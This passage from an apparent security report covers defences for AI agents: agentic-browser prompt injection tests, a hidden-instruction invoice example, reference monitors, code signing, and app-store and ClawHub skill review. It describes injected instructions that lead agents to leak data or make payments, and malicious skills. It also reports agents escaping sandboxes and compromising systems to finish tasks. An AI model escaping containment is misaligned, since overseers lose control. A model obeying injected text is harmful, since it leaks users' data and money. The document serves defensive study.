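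| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The four agents in the top rows could read content from another site and act on a page. A hostile page that hijacks such an agent can make it copy private content from one site into a form on another. The same-origin policy then protects the user only as well as the agent resists prompt injection. The researchers demonstrated this kind of theft with Atlas in Agent Mode. The other three agents had the necessary access, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them.

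These results show what could happen after a successful injection, but give little evidence of how often one succeeds. In one test, the researchers told each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and auto browse refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The study also recorded only the agents' behavior, so a refusal could reflect either the model's training or a technical limit, and only a technical limit offers protection comparable to a browser's sandbox.

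The result for Chrome fits the simpler version of Agent Origin Sets. When asked about a page, Gemini read frames from other sites, though a read-only list could have hidden irrelevant frames from it. All these products may have changed since the tests.

Stricter limits make an agent less useful. Firefox's agent received only the text of the main page, through a button that asked for a summary, so it could do little harm but also couldn't shop or fill in forms. At the other extreme, Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts on pages from any site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended in their paper that people avoid agentic browsers for the time being. In a later summary for the public, they advised caution instead, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

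The study also found that information from different sources can mix in an agent's memory without any injection. At the end of the tests, Comet combined information from several earlier pages and conversations to list animals that a fictional Alice liked. A fake bank page could leave a false phone number in the agent's memory, and the agent might give it to the user weeks later.

Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, tested a different kind of attack, in which the attacker has already exploited a browser flaw and taken over the process that displays a hostile page. Site Isolation should then contain the damage. But in all nine products they tested, two open-source browsers and seven browser extensions, the attacker could still misuse the agent or obtain sensitive data through it. They did not test the leading companies' own browsers, whose code they could not examine as closely.

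### The invoice inside a sandbox

A sandbox can protect the designer's laptop by preventing a hijacked assistant from installing malware or reading files outside an approved folder. But the assistant can follow the instructions in the hidden paragraph without doing either, because they only require a folder, a mailbox and a card that the designer has already made available.

Applying least privilege to each task, instead of to the whole product, could still prevent part of the damage. Paying the week's bills requires reading email and making payments, but not access to her folder of tax returns or the ability to send email. If the harness withdrew both during the task, the assistant couldn't email the tax return from the folder.

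A sandbox protects less when a task needs more access. Suppose the designer asks her assistant to answer her accountant's questions about last year's taxes. The assistant needs to read her tax return and send email. If a hostile message tricks it into emailing the return to a stranger, a sandbox that permits both actions can't stop it. An information-flow rule that allows the return to go only to her accountant could block that email.

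Agent Origin Sets would have a similar limitation if she used her email in a browser. Her mail provider's website is one origin, even though the messages on it come from hundreds of senders. The hostile invoice, her old correspondence and the button for sending email are all on that site. If she once emailed her tax return to her accountant, a copy is there too. The boundary between websites would not stop the agent from sending that copy to the printing company, though Chrome's critic might veto it.

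The task requires her card, so withdrawing access isn't a workable way to stop the $940 payment. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do with it. Here the assistant should be able to use the card, but only for the right amount and payee. A limit of $300 per payment would block the $940 charge and still allow the real bill, but an attacker could ask for $290. A list of approved payees would protect her better, provided that instructions in the invoice can't change the list.

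### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats an app. The model can propose any action, but a separate component, called a reference monitor, checks each proposal against a policy before the harness carries it out. If the monitor works, a hijacked model can propose sending the tax return but can't send it. The check doesn't depend on why the model proposed an action, so it also covers mistakes and cases where the model's own goals conflict with the user's.

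To support this position, the researchers examined 11 attacks on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and several programming agents. They classified each by the security principles it breached.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks | Applied to the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Private data goes only where the policy allows | 11 | The tax return doesn't go to the printing company |
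| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task needs | 6 | Paying bills doesn't give access to tax returns |
| Complete mediation | Every action goes through a check, whichever tool the agent uses | 3 | A file can't avoid the check by leaving through another tool |
| Tamper resistance | Outsiders can't change the rules or the parts that enforce them | 2 | The sender can't join the list of approved payees |
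| Allowing for human error | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 | One hurried click doesn't release the tax return |

Secure information flow is the only principle that all 11 attacks breached. This suggests that sandboxes alone would leave a large gap, because an agent may have a legitimate reason to read the data that an attacker wants.

The exact counts deserve less weight. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specializes in hijacking agents, reported 10 of the 11 attacks, and most of his demonstrations end with stolen data. The classification also involves judgment. The written descriptions of two attacks include additional breaches, and counting them would raise the totals to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tamper resistance. The researchers also didn't build the missing defenses and rerun the attacks,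 so the table shows where protection was lacking but not how well a particular product would perform with it.

### Writing a policy for each request

The main difficulty is deciding what an agent's policy should permit, because the agent's purpose can change with each request. An Android app, by contrast, usually has a fixed purpose. The developer of a flashlight app knows in advance that it needs the phone's light but not the owner's messages.

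Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that works on GitLab, a website for managing software projects. A user asks it to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. A suitable policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, so the agent needs to read the discussion and perhaps related issues, but no longer needs to write anything. The harness could clear the agent's context and create a new policy, which is safe but erases the agent's record of its earlier work. If the harness instead updates the policy while an outsider's text is still in the context, that text might influence what the new policy allows.

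People also make requests in ordinary language, but a reference monitor needs precise rules. "Don't share anything sensitive" doesn't specify whether the designer's address is sensitive, and the answer may depend on whether the recipient is a delivery company or a stranger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a formal policy is correct if it allows the same actions as the original instructions in every situation the system can reach. No program can check this directly, because the instructions are ambiguous. Most existing systems use a language model to translate the instructions into a policy and do not verify the result. If the policy is mistaken, the monitor would still enforce it.

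The policy also needs something more meaningful to check than a browser agent's clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a system called ceLLMate, which checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. A payment has to leave the browser as a request to the payment site, whatever the agent clicks. However, the system needs each site's developers to explain what the site's requests mean, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that this burdens the developers.

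Information-flow control has another problem when a language model processes the data. In ordinary software, labels can follow individual values from one step to the next. But a language model processes its entire context at once, and nobody can yet tell reliably which parts affected a particular output, so the safe choice is to give each output the labels of everything in the context.

By Friday the designer's assistant may have read her tax return, her bank statements and email from 50 people. Anything it writes after that carries the labels "tax," "bank" and "outside sender," even a note confirming a lunch appointment. The policy has to block outgoing messages labeled "tax" to protect the tax return, but that also stops the assistant from sending the note.

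CaMeL reduces this problem by tracking separate values outside the model that plans the task. Researchers are also trying to measure how much each input contributes to an output, for example by removing the tax return from the context and seeing whether the agent's next action changes. Policies can also include exceptions, such as allowing the designer's total income, but not the full return, to go to a mortgage lender. Someone still has to decide when an exception applies, and doing this securely was a long-standing problem before agents existed.

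### When the agent itself breaks out

All these defenses assume that the boundary holds. A capable agent might find and exploit a flaw in its sandbox, even if no attacker has hijacked it. Anthropic reports that its models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to finish a task. During OpenAI's internal tests in 2026, with some safeguards switched off, agents with no outside attacker directing them got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

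*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses this incident as an objection to its own position. It argues that the isolation failed to apply the principles across the whole system, and that such failures don't show that containment is ineffective in general. The paper attributes three advantages to explicit policies. People can understand why a policy allowed or blocked an action. Engineers can check the policy and its enforcement against a specification instead of only testing them on known attacks. And if engineers tighten a policy without changing how the system interprets or enforces it, everything it blocked before stays blocked, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee.

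The reply is reasonable but hard to disprove, since almost any escape can be described afterward as a failure to apply some principle. Evidence that developers can build boundaries that hold against the most capable models would make it more persuasive. The researchers concede that such boundaries are difficult to build and validate, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

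Android's designers assumed that some apps would try to exploit flaws in the operating system. But finding such flaws has usually taken experts time, and most apps never look for them. A capable agent could search for flaws during an ordinary task, and millions of people may run copies of it. This strengthens the case for isolating agents behind several independent boundaries, such as a restricted process inside a micro-VM, and for using components that have already survived years of attacks. In Anthropic's experience, the established isolation software held up, and the failures came from parts the company built itself.

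Even a perfect micro-VM would not protect the designer from the invoice, because a hijacked assistant can send her tax return and pay $940 without escaping the VM.

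## Code signing and proof of origin

A sandbox applies the same limits to a program regardless of who wrote it. Code signing lets a platform treat publishers differently by attaching a cryptographic mark that shows who published the software and that nobody has altered it since. An operating system can then refuse programs from unknown publishers and block programs from publishers caught distributing malware. Developers have begun to extend signing to agents and their extensions. Signing helps least with the designer's invoice, which could come from her real supplier's account and still be malicious.

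### How signing works

On Windows, signing works roughly as follows, as Kim, Kwon and Dumitras explain in *Certified Malware* (2017):

1. The publisher creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone.
2. A certificate authority, a company that vouches for publishers, checks the publisher's identity. It then issues a certificate containing the publisher's name and public key, and signs the certificate itself.
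3. The publisher computes the program's hash and signs the hash with the private key.
4. A timestamping service can add a signed record of the date. The program's signature then remains valid after the certificate expires.
5. When someone installs or opens the program, the operating system computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. It also checks that the certificate leads back to an authority it accepts and that the authority hasn't revoked it.

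If anyone changes the signed part of the program, the hash changes and the check fails. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the publisher's private key signed the program and that the signed part hasn't changed since. It identifies the publisher only if the authority checked the name properly and nobody else has the key. A publisher can also sign malware, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the program is safe.

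Revocation is meant to deal with stolen keys and dishonest publishers. The authority publishes a notice that the certificate is no longer good, along with the date from which this applies. A timestamped program still passes the check if

issue date ≤ date of signing < revocation date

Suppose a thief steals a key on March 1, signs malware on March 10, and the publisher finds out on June 1. If the authority revokes the certificate from June 1, the malware's signature remains valid. If it revokes the certificate from March 1, every legitimate program the publisher signed after that date also stops passing the check. Kim and colleagues found seven certificates whose revocation dates were too late to invalidate the malware. *The Broken Shield*, a later study by some of the same researchers, found that revocation notices also failed to reach some computers, which kept accepting the revoked certificates.

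### Warnings, scans and compulsory signing

Platforms differ in what they do with a program that has no valid signature.

| System | Check before release | Program without a valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| Windows (Authenticode) | An authority checks the identity of publishers who want a certificate | Windows may warn the user, who can usually continue |
| Mac apps from outside the App Store | Apple also scans the app for known malware | macOS blocks it under the default settings |
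| iPhone | Apple verifies the developer's identity and reviews App Store apps | It does not run |

Microsoft introduced Authenticode in 1996 and left signing optional for most programs. When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows shows the publisher's name or warns that the publisher is unknown, but it does nothing more if the user agrees. When Kim and colleagues copied a program with a broken signature from a USB drive, it ran without any warning. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026), Microsoft announced that Windows will move toward running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. Users and administrators will be able to make exceptions, and Microsoft has promised a gradual rollout without giving dates.

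Apple added an automated scan called notarization. Since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, developers who distribute apps outside the App Store have had to sign them and send Apple a copy. If the scan finds no known malware, Apple issues a ticket, which the Mac checks when someone opens the app. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* explains that the developer's signature shows that nobody has tampered with the app, while the ticket shows that Apple found no known malware in the copy it checked. Apple can also cancel a ticket, and Apple's *Learn how Notarization scans for malware* explains that Macs check for cancellations more often than they fetch new malware signatures.

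iPhones require all executable code to be signed with a certificate issued by Apple. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the company verifies each developer's real-world identity before issuing a certificate, so every app in the App Store comes from an identifiable person or organization. Apple considers this a deterrent to writing malicious apps. The signing requirement also helps prevent apps from loading unsigned code later or rewriting themselves.

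### Malware with valid signatures

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. Windows accepted them because the signatures were genuine. The certificate authority later revoked one company's certificate from the date the malware was signed, which also invalidated all the legitimate programs the company had signed after that date.

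Kim and colleagues investigated whether ordinary malware did the same. Among 153,853 signed files, they found 325 that at least 20 antivirus products identified as malware. Of these, 136 had broken signatures, most of them apparently copied from other programs. The other 189 had proper signatures, made with 111 certificates. The researchers worked out how attackers had probably obtained most of these:

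- Attackers had compromised 72 certificates belonging to legitimate publishers.
- Authorities had issued 27 to impostors. In 22 cases the attacker used a real company's identity, and in five a shell company's.
- Three belonged to developers whose infected computers inserted malware into programs before the developers signed them. One malware family that spread this way infected 180 developers' machines and about 93,000 computers in all.

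By the time of the study, authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates, and 109 of the 189 malicious files still passed the check. They had revoked 80% of the shell companies' certificates but only 15% of the compromised ones. One possible reason is that revoking a compromised certificate can also disable its rightful owner's software.

These counts are better evidence of how attackers get signatures than of how common signed malware is. The number of malware samples would have risen to 1,136 if only five antivirus products had needed to agree that a file was malicious.

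Even an invalid signature could help an attacker. Kim and colleagues copied signatures from other software onto five known ransomware samples, and 34 antivirus products that had detected the originals missed at least one of the altered versions. The researchers suspect that these products scanned signed files less thoroughly to save time and didn't check the signatures correctly. A signature can therefore make people less safe if another defense treats it as evidence that a program is harmless.

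The problem has continued on a larger scale. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, identified 11,797 certificates from recognized authorities that attackers had used to sign malware. Authorities had revoked 17.6% of them, compared with 24.3% in the 2017 study, though the two studies gathered their samples differently. More than 91,000 malware samples still passed Microsoft's own verification tool. Some attackers get several certificates under nearly identical names, for example by replacing a lowercase L with a capital I, so that if an authority revokes one, the others keep working.

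Apple's scan has also missed malware. In August 2020 a website imitating Homebrew, a tool popular with programmers, offered visitors a fake Flash Player update containing Shlayer, one of the most common kinds of Mac malware. Apple had notarized the installer. Objective-See, a Mac security site, reported this, and Apple revoked the certificates on Friday, August 28. By Sunday the website was distributing new copies that Apple had notarized under another developer's name. Similar campaigns had usually failed because macOS blocked their unnotarized installers, so the scan made attacks harder. But an attacker who had found a way past the scan needed only a new developer account to continue.

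### What an agent takes in

An agent's behavior depends on its own program and on the extensions, tool descriptions, messages from other agents, and ordinary web pages and email it reads. A tool description is a short explanation, written for the model, of what a tool does and how to call it. Someone could sign any of these, but a signature would be less useful for some than for others.

| What the agent takes in | Who could sign it | What a valid signature leaves open |
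|---|---|---|
| The agent program | Its maker | Whose instructions the agent is following |
| An extension | Its developer or a marketplace | Whether its instructions are harmful, and what it fetches later |
| A tool description | The tool's developer | Whether the tool does what the description promises |
| A message from another agent | The operator of that agent | Whether someone has hijacked the sender |
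| A web page or email | The website or mail domain | Who wrote each part, and who controls the account |

Agent programs and extensions most resemble conventional software. A developer releases a version, many people receive the same copy, and a platform can block it everywhere if it proves harmful. Other items, such as messages from other agents, may be new each time. A message from another company's agent might carry a valid signature and still contain an attacker's instructions, because a hijacked agent would sign it as usual. The email worm Morris II could have spread between assistants even if they had signed everything they sent.

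### Signed agents and extensions in 2026

Microsoft has gone furthest in applying code signing to agents. In October 2025 it set a rule that agents using Windows' new agent features must be signed by a trusted source, so that it can revoke and block malicious or badly behaved ones. If the designer's assistant runs entirely on its maker's servers, Windows has no agent program on her laptop to check.

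Microsoft applies a similar rule to tool servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Windows keeps a registry of these servers on each computer. Microsoft says that under the default policy it announced in November 2025, the registry shows agents only servers that are packaged and signed and that declare the capabilities they need. Developers can relax these checks for testing.

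Each server also gets its own identity. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025 furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers* (2025) describes a proxy between agents and tool servers that verifies which agent is calling, enforces permissions and logs the call. By June 2026, Microsoft was presenting identity as a basic part of Windows' security for agents, alongside containment.

Companies are also keeping records of the agents they use. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in its management service, Agent 365, since May. A company can use a register to look up who owns an agent, but an entry doesn't prove that anyone signed the agent's code.

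Signing is less advanced at ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw's extensions. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes how ClawHub scans and evaluates each skill before listing it. Signing would be the last step, but at the end of May 2026 ClawHub had only proposed it. A signature would let an agent confirm that the skill it loads is the version ClawHub checked. NVIDIA, which supplies one of ClawHub's scanners, already describes its own "verified" skills as scanned, reviewed, signed and documented.

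These measures help against an agent or extension built to do harm, since a platform can trace it to a publisher and revoke it. They help much less against a hijacked agent. If the designer's assistant is hijacked and emails her tax return to a stranger, a log based on signed identities would correctly record that her own assistant sent it. Revoking the assistant's certificate would shut it down for every user, although its maker had done nothing malicious.

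### Instructions fetched after signing

A signature covers a program as it was when the publisher signed it, but the program can download harmful code later. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes a signed and notarized Mac app that posed as an installer for a messaging program. When someone ran the app, it downloaded and executed a script from the attacker's server. Apple's notarization scan could not have found the script because the app didn't contain it. Apple revoked the certificate after Xhaflaire's company, Jamf, reported the app.

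Attackers don't need their own certificate if the settings that control a legitimate program lie outside its signature. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025), an essay by a former Microsoft manager who was responsible for Authenticode, gives the example of ScreenConnect. Technicians use this program to control other people's computers remotely. Its installer stored the controlling server's address in a part of the file that the signature didn't cover, so attackers could substitute their own server's address without invalidating the signature. Blocking the certificate would also have disabled the program for businesses that relied on it. The essay proposes that whoever controls a customized program's behavior should have to sign it.

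This proposal is hard to apply to agents because any text an agent reads may affect its behavior. It is more practical for extensions, but a signed skill could still consist of one harmless-looking line telling the agent to fetch the latest instructions from a website and follow them. Whoever controls the website could then change what the skill does for every user without editing the signed file.

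Earlier assistants had the same weakness. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. They also cite attacks in which a tool server changes its tool descriptions after the user has accepted them.

A downloaded paragraph can change an agent's behavior as much as a new program would. The iPhone's rule against loading unsigned code would not stop this, because the rule applies to executable code and the phone's kernel treats the paragraph as data.

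A marketplace could require each extension to contain all its instructions, so that any change needs a new signed version. Windows does something similar for tool descriptions. Microsoft's *MCP containment* says a tool server must list its tools before it can run in Windows' contained environment, and Microsoft's *MCP server overview* adds that servers installed without a verified package identity can't run there. These requirements make it harder for a server to change a description after approval, but a tool's results can't be set in advance. A tool that looks up exchange rates has to return something new each day, and an attacker who controls it can add instructions to the answer.

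Extensions could still fetch current information, provided the harness treats it as outside text. For example, a signed skill for filing taxes might download this year's rules, but the downloaded text would not inherit the skill's permissions.

### A genuine email from a stolen account

Suppose the printing company is one of the designer's regular suppliers, and an attacker has stolen the password to its mailbox. The attacker uses the company's real address to send her the invoice with the hidden paragraph. Many mail providers sign outgoing messages with a key belonging to the sender's domain, so that the recipient's provider can check them. This message passes the check because the company's mail system did send it and nobody altered it on the way.

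This resembles malware signed with a stolen key, except that revoking the key is even less useful. If the company's mail provider revoked it, the company's genuine messages would fail the check too. The provider can lock the attacker out once someone notices the theft, but by then the designer's assistant may have acted on the invoice.

Stricter signing would help in some cases. The company could sign its invoices with a separate key kept away from the mailbox. The attacker could then send email but not produce a signed invoice. The infected developers in the 2017 study show the limit of this approach. An attacker who has taken over the computer that prepares the invoices can change one before the company signs it.

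### Loosening a rule without conferring trust

Proof of origin can still be useful if the harness treats it as one fact among several. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that authenticated origin could justify loosening a specific restriction. For example, an agent might have more freedom to follow a service's manual if the service signed it, or to use a code change if it came from a project's verified maintainer. But the harness must not trust something just because it is authenticated, since authentication establishes where it came from, not whether it is safe or correct. A policy has to authorize each loosened restriction, and the harness must still check every action.

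For the designer's bills, the policy might require her approval for payments unless three conditions hold: the email is verifiably from a supplier she has approved, the amount is under $300, and the money goes to the account already on file. Her assistant could then pay the usual $240 without interrupting her. Verifying the email's origin would not be enough to let the assistant use a new account number, pay $940 or open her tax returns.

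This rule works well against the stolen mailbox. The attacker can make the assistant pay the printing company money the user doesn't owe, but can't redirect the payment. The user could probably recover an overpayment from a supplier she knows. Without the check on origin, anyone could trigger such a payment by forging the company's address.

The protection is weaker when the verified sender is also supposed to receive the information. The designer might let her assistant send tax documents to her accountant whenever an authenticated email from the accountant requests them. If an attacker takes over the accountant's mailbox, the request has the right origin, the reply goes to an approved address, and the attacker gets the documents. To prevent this, the designer would have to confirm the request some other way, such as by calling the accountant.

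## Reviewing apps and agent extensions before release

Code signing identifies a program's publisher. A store that reviews software also examines what a program does before offering it, and removes it if it later proves harmful. Apple and Google have reviewed phone apps this way for over a decade. Marketplaces for agent extensions are much newer. ClawHub, which distributes extensions for the OpenClaw agent, added many of its checks only after attackers had started using it.

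### From registration to removal

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) and Google's account of its own work in 2025 describe roughly the same process:

1. The developer registers and gives proof of identity. Apple turned down more than 138,000 enrollments in 2025.
2. The developer submits an app, and the store's software scans it for signs of malware, fraud and privacy violations. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes.
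3. Human reviewers examine the app. Both companies now use AI models to help them find suspicious patterns.
4. The store lists the app or rejects it. A rejected developer can fix the problem and submit the app again.
5. The store reviews updates and keeps checking apps that it already offers.
6. If an app proves harmful, the store removes it and may close the developer's account. Copies already on people's phones need separate treatment. Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, checks installed apps and can warn the owner or block the app.

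The fifth step is necessary because an app can pass review as a calculator or puzzle game and later become a tool for financial fraud. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for this in 2025.

### What Apple and Google report

Both companies publish figures on their own performance:

| Company's own figures for 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before release | 2.09 million of 9.10 million submissions | 1.75 million apps |
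| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | More than 80,000 |
| Found outside the store | 28,000 illegitimate apps on pirate storefronts | 27 million new malicious apps |

Most of Apple's rejections had little to do with malware. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* attributes about 1.35 million of them to the "Performance" section of its rules, which covers problems like crashes and unfinished features. Only 151,159 involved the section on safety, although fraud and privacy violations can also fall under other sections. Apple removed 166,899 apps during the year, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a cleanup of outdated apps.

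These figures count what reviewers caught, so they don't measure how much reviewers missed. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that deceptive apps still sometimes get past Apple. Google presents the drop in refused apps from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million as a sign that its defenses discourage attackers, but the number would also have fallen if reviewers had become worse at spotting bad apps.

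Google found 5 million new malicious apps outside its store in 2023, 13 million in 2024 and 27 million in 2025, according to heise's *Google: AI systems blocked 1.75 million malicious apps in 2025*. Part of this increase may come from better detection, since Google introduced the real-time scanning behind these counts only in October 2023.

In August 2025 Google said it had found over 50 times more malware from sources such as browsers and messaging apps than on Google Play. Even if this is only roughly right, it suggests that Google Play is much safer than the alternatives. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from review, because criminals may prefer to distribute malware through sources that don't check apps.

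### Fees and exclusion

A company that decides which apps people can install can also charge for access and keep competitors out. Apple's standard commission on digital purchases is 30%, or 15% for smaller developers. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed the game for offering its own payment system.

Apple defended its control partly on security grounds. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac, where people can install apps from anywhere, had more malware than Apple found acceptable. Epic replied that Apple could screen apps without running the only store, as it does when it notarizes Mac apps. In 2021 the judge rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways to pay. An appeals court upheld both parts of the ruling in 2023 and accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple's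 restrictions. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt for undermining the order, partly by charging a commission of up to 27% on purchases made that way.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further. Since March 2024 it has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, though Apple may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the device. Apple still checks every app in these stores with automated scans and some human review, but it applies fewer rules than in its own store. In August 2026 Apple announced further changes for apps in the EU.

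Apple had combined checking apps, running the only store, and taking a share of sales. The European arrangement makes it possible to separate them. The security argument is strongest for checking apps. It gives some support to having a single store, which can enforce one standard and remove a bad app everywhere at once. It supports taking a share of sales only to the extent that the fees pay for review.

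A single store also gives governments a convenient place to apply pressure. Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because of government demands, 1,213 of them in Russia. If an agent's maker controlled the only source of extensions, it could face the same demands, and could also cite security as a reason to reject a competitor's extension.

### Identity checks outside the store

Google is extending developer identity checks, the first step of store review, to Android apps from outside Google Play. Developers must give Google their legal name, address, email address and phone number, and may also have to provide a government ID, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*.

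Android's developer verification rule took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, reports that it first covers apps from participating stores. The seven participating stores include Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, according to Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement*. The global rollout begins in January 2027. The rule will eventually apply to apps from any source, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. It covers only certified devices, which ship with Google's services. These make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to an estimate cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in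 Four Countries* (2026).

Google's main argument for developer verification is that an anonymous developer whose app is blocked can return under a new name, and verification makes this harder. *Understanding Android developer verification* says Google chose the first four countries for the requirement because those countries were particularly concerned about fraudulent apps, often from the same people. A criminal can still use a stolen identity or a shell company, as some attackers did to obtain code-signing certificates. Verification also doesn't include examining the app itself.

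Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects that developers will have to sign Google's contract, pay a fee and hand over government ID. It reports that F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, calls the change an "existential threat." Users can still install unverified apps if they go through several extra steps and wait 24 hours, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), although the campaign claims they will have no way to opt out. The wait gives someone time to hang up on a scammer who is coaching them through an installation. Google also offers students and hobbyists an account that lets them distribute apps to a limited number of devices without full verification.

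Google (2026) said in June that registered apps already accounted for nearly all installations from Google Play and a large majority of those from elsewhere, so most users may notice little change. Registration mainly burdens small projects and developers with good reasons to remain anonymous, such as those who make apps for political dissidents.

### ClawHub before and after scanning

Most extensions on ClawHub are skills, which are folders with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or other files. The agent first sees a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when they seem useful for a task. VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, warned that a harmful skill could affect a user's entire computer unless they had set up a sandbox.

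By early February 2026, attackers were distributing malicious skills through ClawHub on a large scale. The security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824 as the marketplace grew. Some contained instructions for the agent to install a password-stealing program disguised as a prerequisite. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, eight of which were still available when they published their report on February 5.

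OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. The Hacker News describes the process:

1. ClawHub computes the skill's hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's database.
2. If VirusTotal doesn't know the skill, ClawHub uploads it for analysis, which includes a tool called Code Insight.
3. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the analysis finds benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
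4. It scans all active skills again every day, in case a harmless one has changed.

OpenClaw called this one layer of defense and said more would follow. ClawHub's process was weaker than the phone stores' at two steps. Publishers signed in with an account on GitHub, a code-sharing website that doesn't normally require proof of legal identity. If the scan found a skill benign, no human had to review it.

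Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for financial traders and delivered a program that steals data from Macs.
- One delivered Mac malware already known from the earlier attacks.
- One offered advice on banks and brokerages but always recommended them through links that earned money for its publisher. It took the links from a website, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time.
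- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to help launch a new token. The operator bought the token first at the lowest price and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly identified the third skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. In that case removal was a weak point as well as detection, so a store also needs to act on outsiders' reports.

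The last two skills are harder for antivirus engines to detect because they didn't need to install malware. Many legitimate skills recommend products or make payments, so a reviewer has to work out whose interests the skill serves, which may not be clear from any single action.

Unit 42 did not estimate how many other malicious skills remained, but another team found far more. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a new detector on 37,858 skills from ClawHub, reviewed the results by hand and judged 230 to be malicious. ClawHub was already using VirusTotal and its own scanner.

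### Three scanners with different results

By the end of May, ClawHub had results from three scanners. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in a skill's files. A static analyzer searches the text and code for patterns such as commands that delete files or read passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector is a semantic scanner, meaning it tries to interpret a skill's instructions. It uses a language model to help judge, for example, whether a skill requests more authority than its purpose requires.

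Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, or 52.8%. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

SkillSpector accounts for much of this disagreement because it flagged almost half of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the static analyzer. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, 26,527 had a warning from SkillSpector alone. But the other two scanners also rarely agreed. Their overlap can be measured as

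overlap = skills flagged by both / skills flagged by either

For VirusTotal and the static analyzer, this is 586 / 9,073, or 6.5%. If each had flagged as many skills as it did, but at random, they would still have agreed on about 343.

ClawHub combines the scanners' results with other information, such as a skill's origin, to reach a final verdict:

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analyzer | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
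|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

In the last row, antivirus engines seem good at finding malicious skills and SkillSpector seems nearly useless. Koc and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scanner examines. Antivirus engines look in a skill's files, where malware usually is, while SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and permissions.

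That is a reasonable account of the scanners, but SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of the malicious skills because it had no result for 192 of the 206. It flagged all 14 of the others, so the figure is very weak evidence of how well it detects malicious skills.

The 72.8% also needs caution, because a language model, GPT-5.5, produced 99.6% of the verdicts after receiving the scanners' results. A malware report from VirusTotal presumably made the model more likely to call a skill malicious, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that VirusTotal was right. Koc and colleagues recommend against treating the verdicts as established facts and propose that people review a sample of the disputed cases.

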